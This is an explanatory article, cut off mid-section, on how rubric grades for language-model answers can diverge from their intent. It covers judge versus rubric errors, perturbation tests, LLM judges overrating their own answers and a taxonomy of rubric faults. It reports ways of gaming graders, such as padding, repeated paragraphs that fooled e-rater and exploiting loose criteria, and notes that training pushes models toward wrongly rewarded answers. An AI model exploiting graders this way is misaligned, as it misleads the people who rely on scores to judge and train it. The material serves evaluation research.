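# Stress-testing evaluation rubrics for AI systems: searching for cases where the grade disagrees with the intent

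## What a rubric is and how its grade can depart from its intent

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and AI developers now use them to grade the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use the grades to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. Each criterion is a requirement that an answer meets or fails, though some rubrics use a scale instead. Most criteria carry a weight, a number of points that reflects how much the criterion matters. The person or model that applies the rubric is the judge. The judge is now usually a language model, since few organisations can pay people to read thousands of answers.

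Every rubric is meant to measure some quality, called the intended standard, but the grade can disagree with that standard. Suppose a shoe shop runs a chatbot and grades its replies with the four criteria below. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of boots. The chatbot replies warmly that she has 60 days and can start the return from her orders page, but the shop's policy allows only 30 days.

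| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold for the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| States how long the customer has to return the item | +5 | Yes |
| Explains how to start a return | +3 | Yes |
| Has a friendly tone | +2 | Yes |
| Blames the customer | −4 | No |

The reply earns full marks, but anyone at the shop would see that it is bad because it gives the wrong number of days. A customer who believes it may try to return boots on day 45, when the shop will no longer take them back. None of the four criteria checks whether the number of days is right. In 2026 several research groups published methods for deliberately finding answers like this one.

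### From criteria to a score

The usual score adds up the weights of the criteria that hold for the answer and divides by the most that any answer could earn:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. In the version in *RAR^2* (2026), a paper on rubric scores in training, the numerator includes negative weights but the denominator does not, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a bad enough answer can score below 0.

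The 60-day reply scores (5 + 3 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 1. If the shop spots the problem and adds a fifth criterion, "states a policy that the shop does not have", with a weight of −8, the same reply drops to (10 − 8) / 10 = 0.2.

Other papers calculate the grade differently. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an answer also earns points for each fault it avoids, and its total is divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. By that rule the 60-day reply gets 10 points for meeting the positive criteria and 4 for not blaming the customer, out of 22, which is 0.64. A blank reply gets 12 out of 22, or 0.55, because it commits no faults. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, uses a veto, in which one confirmed fault of a listed kind cancels all other credit. If the invented policy counted as such a fault, the reply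 would score 0. The same criteria and verdicts can therefore yield 0.2, 0.64 or 0, so a rubric with sound criteria can still give a bad grade because of how it combines them.

A rubric's weights can also fail to reflect its intent. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall, and define an essential criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response". In a weighted sum, though, an omission lowers the grade only by the missing item's weight, so an answer that omits something essential can still get a respectable grade by meeting the other criteria.

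### Rubrics for one task and rubrics for many

Some rubrics are written for a single task. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries. The documentation of a public reimplementation, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, puts the total at more than 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. About 39% of them concern completeness and 33% accuracy, and the rest cover awareness of context, clarity of communication and following instructions. In the documentation's illustrative rubric for a conversation with a diabetic woman who is afraid of needles, an answer earns 7 points for safety monitoring instructions and 6 for addressing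 her fear, and loses 8 for fabricating clinical information.

Each criterion of this kind is a yes-or-no statement about one small thing. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls rubrics made of such criteria atomic. It distinguishes them from analytic rubrics, which score several broad dimensions, and holistic rubrics, which use a single overall judgment.

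Other rubrics cover a whole family of tasks. Reuse saves labour, but the wording has to stay general, and anyone who meets the same rubric often enough can learn where the easy points are. *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024), a blog post by a mathematics olympiad coach, describes this problem in olympiad marking. On the traditional scale of 0 to 7, solving either part of a two-part problem might earn 2 points, while solving both earned 7. Newer marking schemes tend to divide the 7 points into chunks and add them up. The coach complains that this teaches contestants to collect small amounts of partial credit, for instance by working out as many special cases as they can with no intention of solving the problem. He calls a rubric exploitable if knowing it encourages a contestant to do anything other than solve more problems. He draws on experience and offers no data, but the weighted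 sum above is additive in the way he objects to. A trick that works on a reused rubric works on every task the rubric covers, which is why some attacks target reused rubrics in particular.

### Judge error and rubric error

A grade can depart from the intended standard because of the judge or because of the rubric. A judge error is a wrong verdict on a criterion. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a paper on grading software fixes without running them, gives an unusually clear example. The task was to set the default access permissions for uploaded files in the web framework Django. Twelve of the fourteen systems that submitted a fix made the same effective change as the reference solution. Four of those twelve fixes contained no other changes, yet the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. The rubric cannot explain that gap, because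 all four fixes did the same thing.

A rubric error remains even when the judge gets every verdict right. The 60-day reply is an example, and judges commonly work under instructions that guarantee this result. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) tells the judge to consider a single criterion, "not overall response quality", and not to fail that criterion because some other part of the task is weak. This stops one flaw from lowering every verdict, but it also means that a judge who follows the instructions must pass the 60-day reply. The guidelines in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) require the rubric's writers to ensure that any answer that meets all the positive criteria and triggers none of the negative ones is truly good. One bad answer with full marks and correct verdicts is enough to show that a rubric does not meet this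 requirement.

Either kind of error can push the grade up or down. A high grade for an answer that falls short of the intended standard is a false accept, and a low grade for an answer that meets it is a false reject. The shoe shop could run into all four combinations:

| | False accept | False reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge error** | The rubric requires the correct window of 30 days. The reply promises 60, and the judge passes it because it mentions a window. | The reply writes "thirty days" in words, and the judge, looking for the figure 30, fails it. |
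| **Rubric error** | No criterion covers whether the window is correct, so the 60-day reply gets full marks. | The customer has already started her return. A short, correct reply loses 3 points for not explaining how to start one. |

Judges err in both directions, passing work that should fail and failing work that should pass. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes examples of both. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed a report on a criterion that limited all its information to 2019–2023. The judge had checked the stated time frame but missed older evidence in the text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right software filter because the answer never called the filter a necessary safeguard.

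The distinction matters for repairs because a better judge can't fix a missing criterion. But it is less clear in practice than in the table, because many criteria contain words with several fair readings. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and they describe how a language model may settle on one reading where people would have argued about it. If the shop's judge fails a brisk but courteous reply for lacking a "friendly tone", someone would have to ask the rubric's writers what they meant to tell whether the judge misread the criterion or they wrote it badly.

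### Reliability and validity

Educational testing has long distinguished reliability, whether a test gives the same result when repeated, from validity, whether the result means what people take it to mean. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would nearly always agree on the score, but it would be weak evidence of how well a child writes. As an extreme case, they imagine an AI marker that grades essays only by length, which would produce highly reproducible but nearly worthless grades.

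In the Django case, the same fix earned different grades, which is a failure of reliability. The 60-day reply is a failure of validity, and would be even if a hundred judges agreed on its full marks. Papers often report agreement between judges, which is easy to compute but cannot reveal an error in the rubric. HealthBench has a more demanding check. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 as the judge and tested how reliable its grading was. Inspect Evals describes the test set, which has more than 60,000 examples for comparing a judge's verdict on a criterion with the majority view of physicians. This comparison can reveal judge errors, but not whether the physicians forgot to write a criterion that mattered.

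In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity, which earlier writers had split into separate types, is a single question about what scores mean and what follows from using them. His account is the usual source for two threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out part of what it should measure. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something unrelated to the target affects the score. The textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* adds that validity is a matter of degree. The shop's rubric suffers from the first threat because it omits accuracy. It would suffer from the second if, say, the judge gave higher marks to longer replies. Someone trying to fool a rubric can exploit both at once, by neglecting whatever the criteria omit and adding whatever they reward for no good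 reason.

AI researchers do not routinely check that their tests are valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Most of the benchmarks compared answers with a fixed key at least some of the time, so the figures reflect the field's general practice more than its use of rubrics.

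### Grading without an answer key

Calling a grade wrong requires knowing the right grade, but nobody has fully written down the intended standard. If the rubric's writers could have done so, they would have used that as the rubric. Every search for disagreements therefore needs a substitute for the intended standard. Common substitutes are human preferences between two answers, panels of experts, rubric-free grades (overall judgments by someone who has not seen the rubric) and verdicts from a stronger judge.

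Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, use two stand-ins together. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human label for the better one, and had experts write a rubric for each pair from the instruction alone. Judges using model-written rubrics matched the human labels 27 percentage points less often than judges using the expert ones. This is strong evidence that model-written rubrics miss things people care about, provided the labels are right. The researchers sought out difficult pairs, including ones where the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone, and these could easily mislead human labellers too.

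Human judges make mistakes more often than one might hope. Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company No More Marking runs writing assessments for schools, report that two people agree about 85% of the time on which of two pieces of creative writing is better. Their AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. When Christodoulou reviewed the largest disagreements between people and AI, most involved a person who had pressed the wrong button or struggled with bad handwriting. Anyone who assumed the human verdicts were correct would have counted those disagreements as AI errors.

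The other stand-ins can also be wrong. Experts disagree, so a panel's verdict is often only the majority's view. A model that grades without the rubric may overrate the same fluent prose that the judge did, and neither it nor a human grader can tell that 60 days is wrong without seeing the shop's returns policy. A stronger judge may repeat the weaker one's mistakes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which weak and strong judges made the same kinds of error in the same proportions. When a grade and a stand-in disagree, then, the error may lie in the stand-in, the judge or the rubric.

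The intended standard may also change during grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic graders for a simple task, extracting up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Two of them began by failing any output containing an item that was not a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs turned the hashtag #Nike into the plain name Nike, and had to decide for the first time whether that was acceptable. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. One admitted to marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

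Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade, but they work those criteria out as they grade. The study was small, with sessions of at most 40 minutes on the tool, so it gives little idea of how far the drift would go. The researchers doubt that more time would have stopped the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

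Criteria drift complicates the idea of a false accept. The shop's owner surely wanted the return window to be correct all along, and the rubric just omitted that requirement. But suppose the chatbot tells a customer that a shop down the road sells the same boots for less, a case the owner may never have considered. If she reads the reply and decides it is unacceptable, the rubric may have left out part of her existing standard, or she may have just extended her standard. The grade looks equally wrong in both cases, and a researcher who asks her afterwards will have trouble telling which happened.

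### Why a random sample is not enough

Checking a random sample of graded answers works well for finding common grading errors but often misses rare ones. If one high-scoring answer in 1,000 is a false accept, a random sample of 100 high-scoring answers will contain no false accepts about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 3,000. If the rate is one in 10,000, even a sample of 5,000, the size of HealthBench, will contain none about 60% of the time.

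An unreliable stand-in makes the problem worse. If 10 of 10,000 high-scoring answers are false accepts, a stand-in that wrongly rejects only 2% of good answers will flag about 200 good answers and at most the 10 bad ones. Someone then has to sort through the flagged answers by hand, using a better stand-in.

Rare grading errors can become common, because training against a rubric pushes a model towards whatever scores well. A wrongly rewarded answer that was one in a thousand before training can become the usual one. Students who know the marking scheme also shift towards answers that score well.

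In a directed search, an attacker tries to write answers that score well but fall short of the intended standard, and a checker decides whether they really do fall short. Thirty successful attacks would show that a rubric has flaws, but not how often those flaws affect the grades of ordinary answers.

The idea is older than today's language models. Around 2000 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for applicants to American graduate schools, was developing e-rater, a program that scored essays using features such as cue words and sentence structure. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to fool it, and their summary in Wendler and Bridgeman's *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014) describes the method. The researchers gave the writers, who included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own assessment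 specialists, a description of the program that included the cue words it focused on. They asked each writer to answer two essay questions, with one essay per question that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer was attempting, then graded the essays on the exam's six-point scale, and their grades served as the stand-in for the intended grade.

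Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays. The writers expected 30 of them to score too high, and 26 did. Only 10 of the 24 attempts to get too low a score worked, so false accepts were much easier to produce than false rejects. Six of the 26 inflated scores were too high by half a point, which means little because the two readers gave identical grades only 52% of the time. The other 20 were too high by a point or more, three of them by at least three points. Repeating the same paragraphs several times was among the most effective tricks.

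Across these essays, e-rater's scores correlated with the two readers' grades at only .42 and .37, while the readers' grades correlated with each other at .82. On ordinary GRE essays, a later version of e-rater correlated with a human reader at .76 to .80, about as well as a second human did. Because the versions differ, the search cannot account for the whole gap. High agreement on ordinary essays is also little evidence of how well e-rater grades an essay that repeats itself five times, since hardly anyone submits one until they learn that it works. Christodoulou writes that she keeps trying to think like an attacker and cannot see a systematic way to game her own AI judges. She may be right, but the evidence would be stronger if 27 people had written essays to try to game them and failed.

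ETS responded to the results by having later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014, *Stumping e-rater*). Attempts to fool automated scoring continued. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, by Les Perelman, describes a program built to show that incoherent prose can earn high scores from several essay-scoring systems if it contains the features they count. In 2018 ETS researchers reported a filter that recognises essays from that particular program.

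## Answers and rubrics changed so that the right grade is known

The simplest search doesn't require knowing the exact grade an answer deserves. A researcher takes an answer that a judge has already graded, makes a change whose correct effect on the grade is known, and has the judge grade it again. At the shoe shop, for example, changing "30 days" to "60 days" in a good reply should lower its grade, whether the original deserved 0.8 or 0.9. If the grade doesn't change as it should, either the judge or the rubric is at fault.

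Some changes should move a grade and others should leave it alone, so a judge needs testing on both. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use two rates:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that preserve the correct verdict}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that change it}$$

Here $x$ is an answer, $Tx$ is the edited answer and $J$ gives the judge's verdict. $S$ is called invariance and $R$ sensitivity. Neither means much alone, because a judge that passes everything has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the criterion. Making a reply more formal should not affect a verdict on accuracy, but it could well affect one on tone.

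Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on scientific claims that they had edited to go further than the evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. At a setting where the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct one. The judges were about 12 percentage points better at noticing edits that made a claim cover more situations than edits that made it sound more certain. The missed changes are judge errors, because the criterion stayed the same and people had settled the right verdict.

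Other experiments are harder to interpret, because an unchanged total score doesn't show whether the judge missed the edit or the rubric had no criterion that covered it.

The edit also has to do what the researcher intended. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) swapped words for synonyms in pupils' science answers and expected the grades to stay the same. Synonyms hurt their judge's accuracy more than any other rewording or typing error they tried, but some of the synonyms had changed the meaning, so the judge was right to mark those answers down. Cruder changes are safer. When the researchers replaced whole answers with fixed text such as "I don't know", or with an instruction to mark the answer correct, the judge rejected over 90% of the replacements.

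### Reversing, deleting and padding

*RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, 2026) applied this method to two widely used benchmarks, HealthBench and WildBench. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) built its benchmark from 1,024 tasks that real users had given to chatbots. Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions, which the judge reads before giving the whole answer a score from 1 to 10, rather than adding up points as on HealthBench.

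Sharma and colleagues damaged answers in three ways. They reversed statements, deleted sentences at random, and added irrelevant text. A reversal might turn "see a doctor today" into "there is no need to see a doctor today". Plotting the score against the share of sentences changed gives a line whose slope shows how strongly the grade responds to damage.

The slope of the score against the share of reversed sentences was about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If both quantities run from 0 to 1, as seems likely, reversing another tenth of an answer's sentences lowers the score by about 0.04 on HealthBench and 0.055 on WildBench. The steeper slope on WildBench is not evidence of a better judge, because the two benchmarks calculate scores very differently.

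Padding had a weaker effect than reversing sentences. Sharma and colleagues often had to perturb over 35% of the sentences to lower the score by even 25%. It is hard to say how much weaker the effect was, because the reversal result is a slope and the padding result is a threshold. If an answer starts at 0.5 and its score falls linearly, a 25% drop is 0.125, which takes reversing about 33% of the sentences on HealthBench and 23% on WildBench. On those assumptions, the gap between padding and reversal could be quite small on HealthBench. For an answer that starts at 0.3, reversing only 20% of the sentences on HealthBench would lower the score by 25%.

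The drop in score after reversal reflects well on both rubrics and judges, since it could happen only if the criteria covered much of what the answers said and the judges detected the change. But the slope is an average, and harm is rarely spread evenly over an answer. Reversing one sentence in twenty would lower a HealthBench score by about 0.02 on average, even though that sentence might warn a patient not to combine two drugs. A rubric can give the warning a large weight, but if it omits the warning, the reversal doesn't lower the score at all.

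Judges have difficulty with small changes even when they have a rubric. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with pairs of nearly identical medical answers, one of which had been made subtly worse. Rubrics helped the judge tell them apart, but it still scored the better answer higher in fewer than 40% of pairs. Either the judge or the rubric could be at fault, because even a good judge would score the two answers equally if no criterion covered the altered detail.

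The main figures in *RubricRobustness* concern reversal and padding, while *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence on deletion. Its researchers built rubrics for financial research reports written by AI agents, grouping yes-or-no checks under questions that a good report should address, such as what advantage a company has over its rivals. They then removed every passage that answered one chosen question, rather than deleting sentences at random. The average score on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another, GPT-6-luna. Scores on questions that shared no deleted passage changed only about as much as when the judges regraded an unaltered report.

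This is a better test than random deletion because the researchers knew which part of the grade should fall. A random deletion may remove a sentence that no criterion needs, or even a mistake, and then the score should stay the same or rise. The result is also encouraging about recent judges, though the score fell on only 20 of the 27 questions with one judge and 22 with the other. Some of the exceptions may be judge errors, and others may be questions that the report had hardly answered in the first place.

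### Should padding lower a grade?

*RubricRobustness* assumes that a trustworthy grader should lower its score whenever someone damages an answer. That is hard to dispute when statements are reversed, at least when the original statements were true. Whether padding should lower the score depends on the rubric.

Suppose someone inserts a paragraph about the history of shoelaces into a correct reply from the shoe shop. The paragraph changes none of the verdicts on the shop's four criteria, so a judge that follows the rubric has to leave the grade alone. Lowering it would be a judge error, even if the shop wants short replies. In that case, the rubric is wrong because it doesn't ask for them. If the shop doesn't care about length, nothing is wrong.

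HealthBench has criteria about length, but not every conversation's rubric need include one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reproduces the HealthBench grading prompt, which uses "Is overly verbose" as an example of an undesirable criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) sorted HealthBench criteria by topic and found long or repetitive answers among the five leading topics in the group that its judge marked as not met. If a rubric has such a criterion, a judge that ignores a large amount of filler is probably making an error. Otherwise, padding can at most reveal a gap in the rubric, and only if the physicians who wrote the rubric would have wanted to penalize padding.

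The complaint is stronger on WildBench. The judge there scores overall quality, and Lin and colleagues define a 9 or 10 as a perfect response. An answer that is one-third off topic is not perfect, so a judge that gives it top marks is misapplying the scale. Lin and colleagues correct for length only when the judge compares two answers, not when it scores one on its own. In a comparison, a narrow win becomes a tie if the winner is much longer.

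Other researchers expect padding to have no effect. Wang and colleagues' score measures only how much of the required analysis a report contains, so irrelevant text shouldn't change it. When they added 40% irrelevant text to 30 reports, the padded reports scored 1.1 points higher on a 100-point scale with one judge and 0.8 points higher with the other. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, but the test was too small to rule out an increase of 2 or 3 points. They also regraded the untouched reports, which was a useful precaution. With the DeepSeek judge, those scores fell by 2.5 points even though the reports hadn't changed, so a comparison with the original grades would have made padding look slightly harmful.

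Padding should therefore lower a grade only if the rubric penalises it or requires an overall judgment. Otherwise an unchanged grade is correct under the rubric, and the people who wrote the rubric should decide whether it is adequate. Even where a penalty is right, the method doesn't determine how large it should be. There is no obvious reason why an answer with 35% filler should lose a quarter of its score rather than a tenth or a half.

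### Reversing the criterion

Researchers can also keep the answer the same and change the rubric, for example by reversing a criterion. The judge should then reverse its verdict. Unlike a criterion with a planted fault, a reversed criterion can be as clear as the original.

Bagaria and colleagues tried this on HealthBench after finding that a classifier they trained could predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. The judge might have been reacting to the wording of the criteria and paying little attention to the answers, but some criteria might also just be harder to meet. To test these explanations, they changed one thing at a time.

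The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For the reversed-criterion test, the researchers took 1,000 conversations with answers from two other small models, Gemma and Llama, and had a third, Mistral-7B, rewrite a criterion to mean the opposite. In a separate test, they left the criterion unchanged and had Mistral-7B write one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs.

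| | Expected change of verdict | "Met" both times | "Not met" both times | Change in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion reversed, Gemma's answers | 16.8% | 0.8% | 82.4% | Not applicable |
| Criterion reversed, Llama's answers | 32.2% | 3.1% | 64.7% | Not applicable |
| Answer reversed | 37.7% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 17.8% |

On reversed criteria, the judge did worse than a coin toss, which would change the verdict half the time. In nearly all the failures, though, it marked both versions as not met, which is sometimes correct. Suppose "tells the patient to take the drug with food" becomes "tells the patient to take the drug without food". An answer that never mentions food meets neither. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the rewriting had reversed the meaning, but this pair would pass that check. Small models leave a lot out of their medical answers, so an unknown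 share of the 82.4% may be correct verdicts.

The reversed answers give stronger evidence of judge errors. One answer in each pair was supposed to meet the criterion and the other to break it. The judge graded both correctly in only 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. In 17.8% of pairs, it passed the bad answer and failed the good one. Mistral-7B may have failed to make some answers meet or break the criterion as instructed, although the researchers inspected those answers too. Any other wrong grades are the judge's errors, because it was given the criterion.

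A neater way to test the rubric itself is to split criteria that bundle several requirements. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examines such criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. Splitting "mentions A and B" into two criteria should raise scores, because an answer with only A now gets partial credit. Splitting "mentions A or B" should lower them, because A alone no longer gets full credit. If the judge had only become stricter, scores would fall in both cases. Scores moving in opposite directions would suggest that the bundling caused the change, which is a rubric error if the bundled points misstate what the physicians wanted.

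### How far the result carries to stronger judges

Qwen2.5-7B is a weak judge by current standards, so its low rate of changed verdicts, 16.8% of pairs, may not hold for leading models. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, who kept the criteria but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted the scores back to the normal scale and compared them with the original scores. Because judges don't always give the same score twice, they also repeated the grading on the normal scale as a baseline.

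On a set of news summaries, GPT-5.4 repeated its own score 86.2% of the time on the normal scale and 81.9% of the time after the reversal, a loss of about 4 percentage points. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini lost 25 points. GPT-5.4 lost no more than about 4 points on four of the five benchmarks, but 15.5 on the one with a ten-point scale. Larger models did not always do better; a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters did worse than one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks. These are judge errors, because the wording clearly defined each number. Still, reading a reversed scale is easier than applying a reversed medical criterion, so good results here are only weak evidence about the harder task.

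In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the reversed answers. They had a model rewrite responses so that the correct label changed, then asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick to label them. On average the four judges gave the right label 63% of the time on one safety benchmark and 50% on another, where their scores ranged from 30% to 70%. This is weak evidence that larger models may have trouble too, because the researchers used only about ten original responses per benchmark and the judges varied so much on the second.

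Together with the deletion results from *RubricAtlas*, this suggests that stronger judges respond to large changes but could still make many errors on subtle ones. Repeating the reversed-criterion test directly would take little work. Each reversed criterion would need to be a strict denial of the original, such as "does not tell the patient to take the drug with food", so that exactly one of the two could be true of any response.

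### Judges grading their own answers

A grade should also stay the same when the only difference is who wrote the answer. This is harder to test, because different models write different answers and one may deserve a better grade. Pombal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where a computer can work out the right verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", which code can check. For the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, the researchers turned each hidden test into a criterion. The judge had to say whether the program would pass the test, and the researchers ran the program to find the correct verdict.

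They looked at the criteria that an answer really failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway:

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on the judge's own answers}}{\text{average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio divides by the rate for other models because some judges are lenient with all models.

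On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, compared with 6 for gpt-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was far more likely to make mistakes in its own favour. The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above 1 once the researchers allowed for chance.

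GPT-5 might simply write better programs, whose remaining bugs are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping answers according to how often all twelve judges misjudged them. Among the hardest answers, GPT-5's ratio fell to about 14, which is still very large. For gpt-oss-120B it fell to 1.1, so difficulty may explain much of that model's apparent bias on those answers. A model may also misunderstand a problem in the same way when writing a program and when judging it, which would make it grade its own work too generously even without a preference for that work. But on LiveCodeBench, the nine open models had a ratio of 1.88 when judging answers they identified as their own and 0.72 on those they didn't, so recognition may contribute to the bias.

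These are all judge errors that better wording could not have fixed, because the criteria were already as objective as criteria can be. More reasoning did not reduce the bias on IFEval either. A majority vote among five judges from different families helped on LiveCodeBench, cutting the ratio on GPT-5's answers from 20 to about 4.

HealthBench has no verdicts that a program can check, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. After subtracting each judge's average leniency, they found that the small model Gemma 3 4B overscored itself by almost 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by 4.6. Either bias could change a close ranking. Some other models showed little or no bias in their own favor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overscored itself by 1.5 points and Qwen3 235B by only 0.2, while Gemma 3 12B scored itself 2 points too low.

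These figures are less reliable than those for code because the panel's majority can be wrong. GPT-5 might sometimes be right that its answer meets a criterion when the majority grades it as failing. On the other hand, the panel included gpt-oss-120B, a relative of GPT-5, which could have hidden some of the bias. When the researchers removed a judge's relatives from the panel, GPT-5's self-preference ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to about 1.67.

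The rubric may also contribute to self-preference, which was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, and stronger on criteria that describe faults than on those that describe merits. A vague requirement to communicate clearly leaves a judge room to favour its own answers, and more exact wording might leave less. Exact wording may not remove the bias entirely, since judges on LiveCodeBench favoured their own programs even when the criterion was a test that the program either passed or failed.

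## Faults planted in expert-written rubrics

The same approach works without grading any answers, so judge errors can't affect the result. A researcher takes an expert-written rubric, damages it in a known way, and checks whether a measure of rubric quality changes as it should.

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, did this with 60 human-written rubrics from two benchmarks. GDPval has professional tasks, such as reviewing how a county's ambulance crews handled suspected heart attacks. Terminal-Bench has jobs that an AI agent does by typing commands into a computer, such as writing a small program to a detailed specification. The researchers work at Snorkel AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models.

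### Nine kinds of fault

RIFT, short for "rubric failure mode taxonomy", lists nine ways rubrics go wrong. The table below applies them to an improved version of the shoe shop's rubric, in which one criterion now reads "states that the customer has 30 days to return the item".

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The verdict depends on the judge's taste | "Gives suitable information about returns" |
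| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact but has nothing to check it against | "States the correct return window" |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | "States the 30-day window and has a friendly tone" |
| Rigid | Only one of many acceptable answers passes | "Contains the sentence 'You have 30 days to return your item'" |
| Misaligned | The criterion rewards something the task didn't ask for | "Persuades the customer to keep the boots" |
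| Redundant | Two criteria check the same thing | A second criterion reads "says that returns close after 30 days" |
| Missing | Nothing checks a requirement of the task | The shop deletes the criterion |
| Hackable | An easily faked surface feature earns the points | "Mentions the return policy" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | The weights don't match the criteria's importance | Friendly tone earns 5 points and the return window 2 |

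The categories overlap. The shop's original criterion, "states how long the customer has to return the item", is hackable because any number of days satisfies it. The rubric is also missing a criterion about accuracy, so either label fairly describes why the 60-day reply got full marks.

Annotators still agreed fairly well when they applied an earlier list of eight faults. In a shorter conference version of the paper, Qi, Dickens and colleagues report that pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 87% of the time. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The earlier list treated misaligned and rigid criteria as one fault and had no category for weights. It also included "low signal", for rubrics so generic that good and bad answers would score about the same.

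Three experts built that list from 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. They first wrote free-form criticisms of 25 rubrics, which GPT-5.2 sorted into a draft list. Over three more rounds, they labelled new rubrics and revised the definitions until they found no new faults. The agreement figures come from the last round, in which three annotators labelled only ten rubrics, giving 30 comparisons per fault. Agreement ranged from 80% on misaligned or rigid criteria to 93% on hackable and low-signal rubrics, a difference of four comparisons. If the annotators were the same experts who had refined the definitions, as seems likely, newcomers would probably agree less.

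### Making the faulty versions

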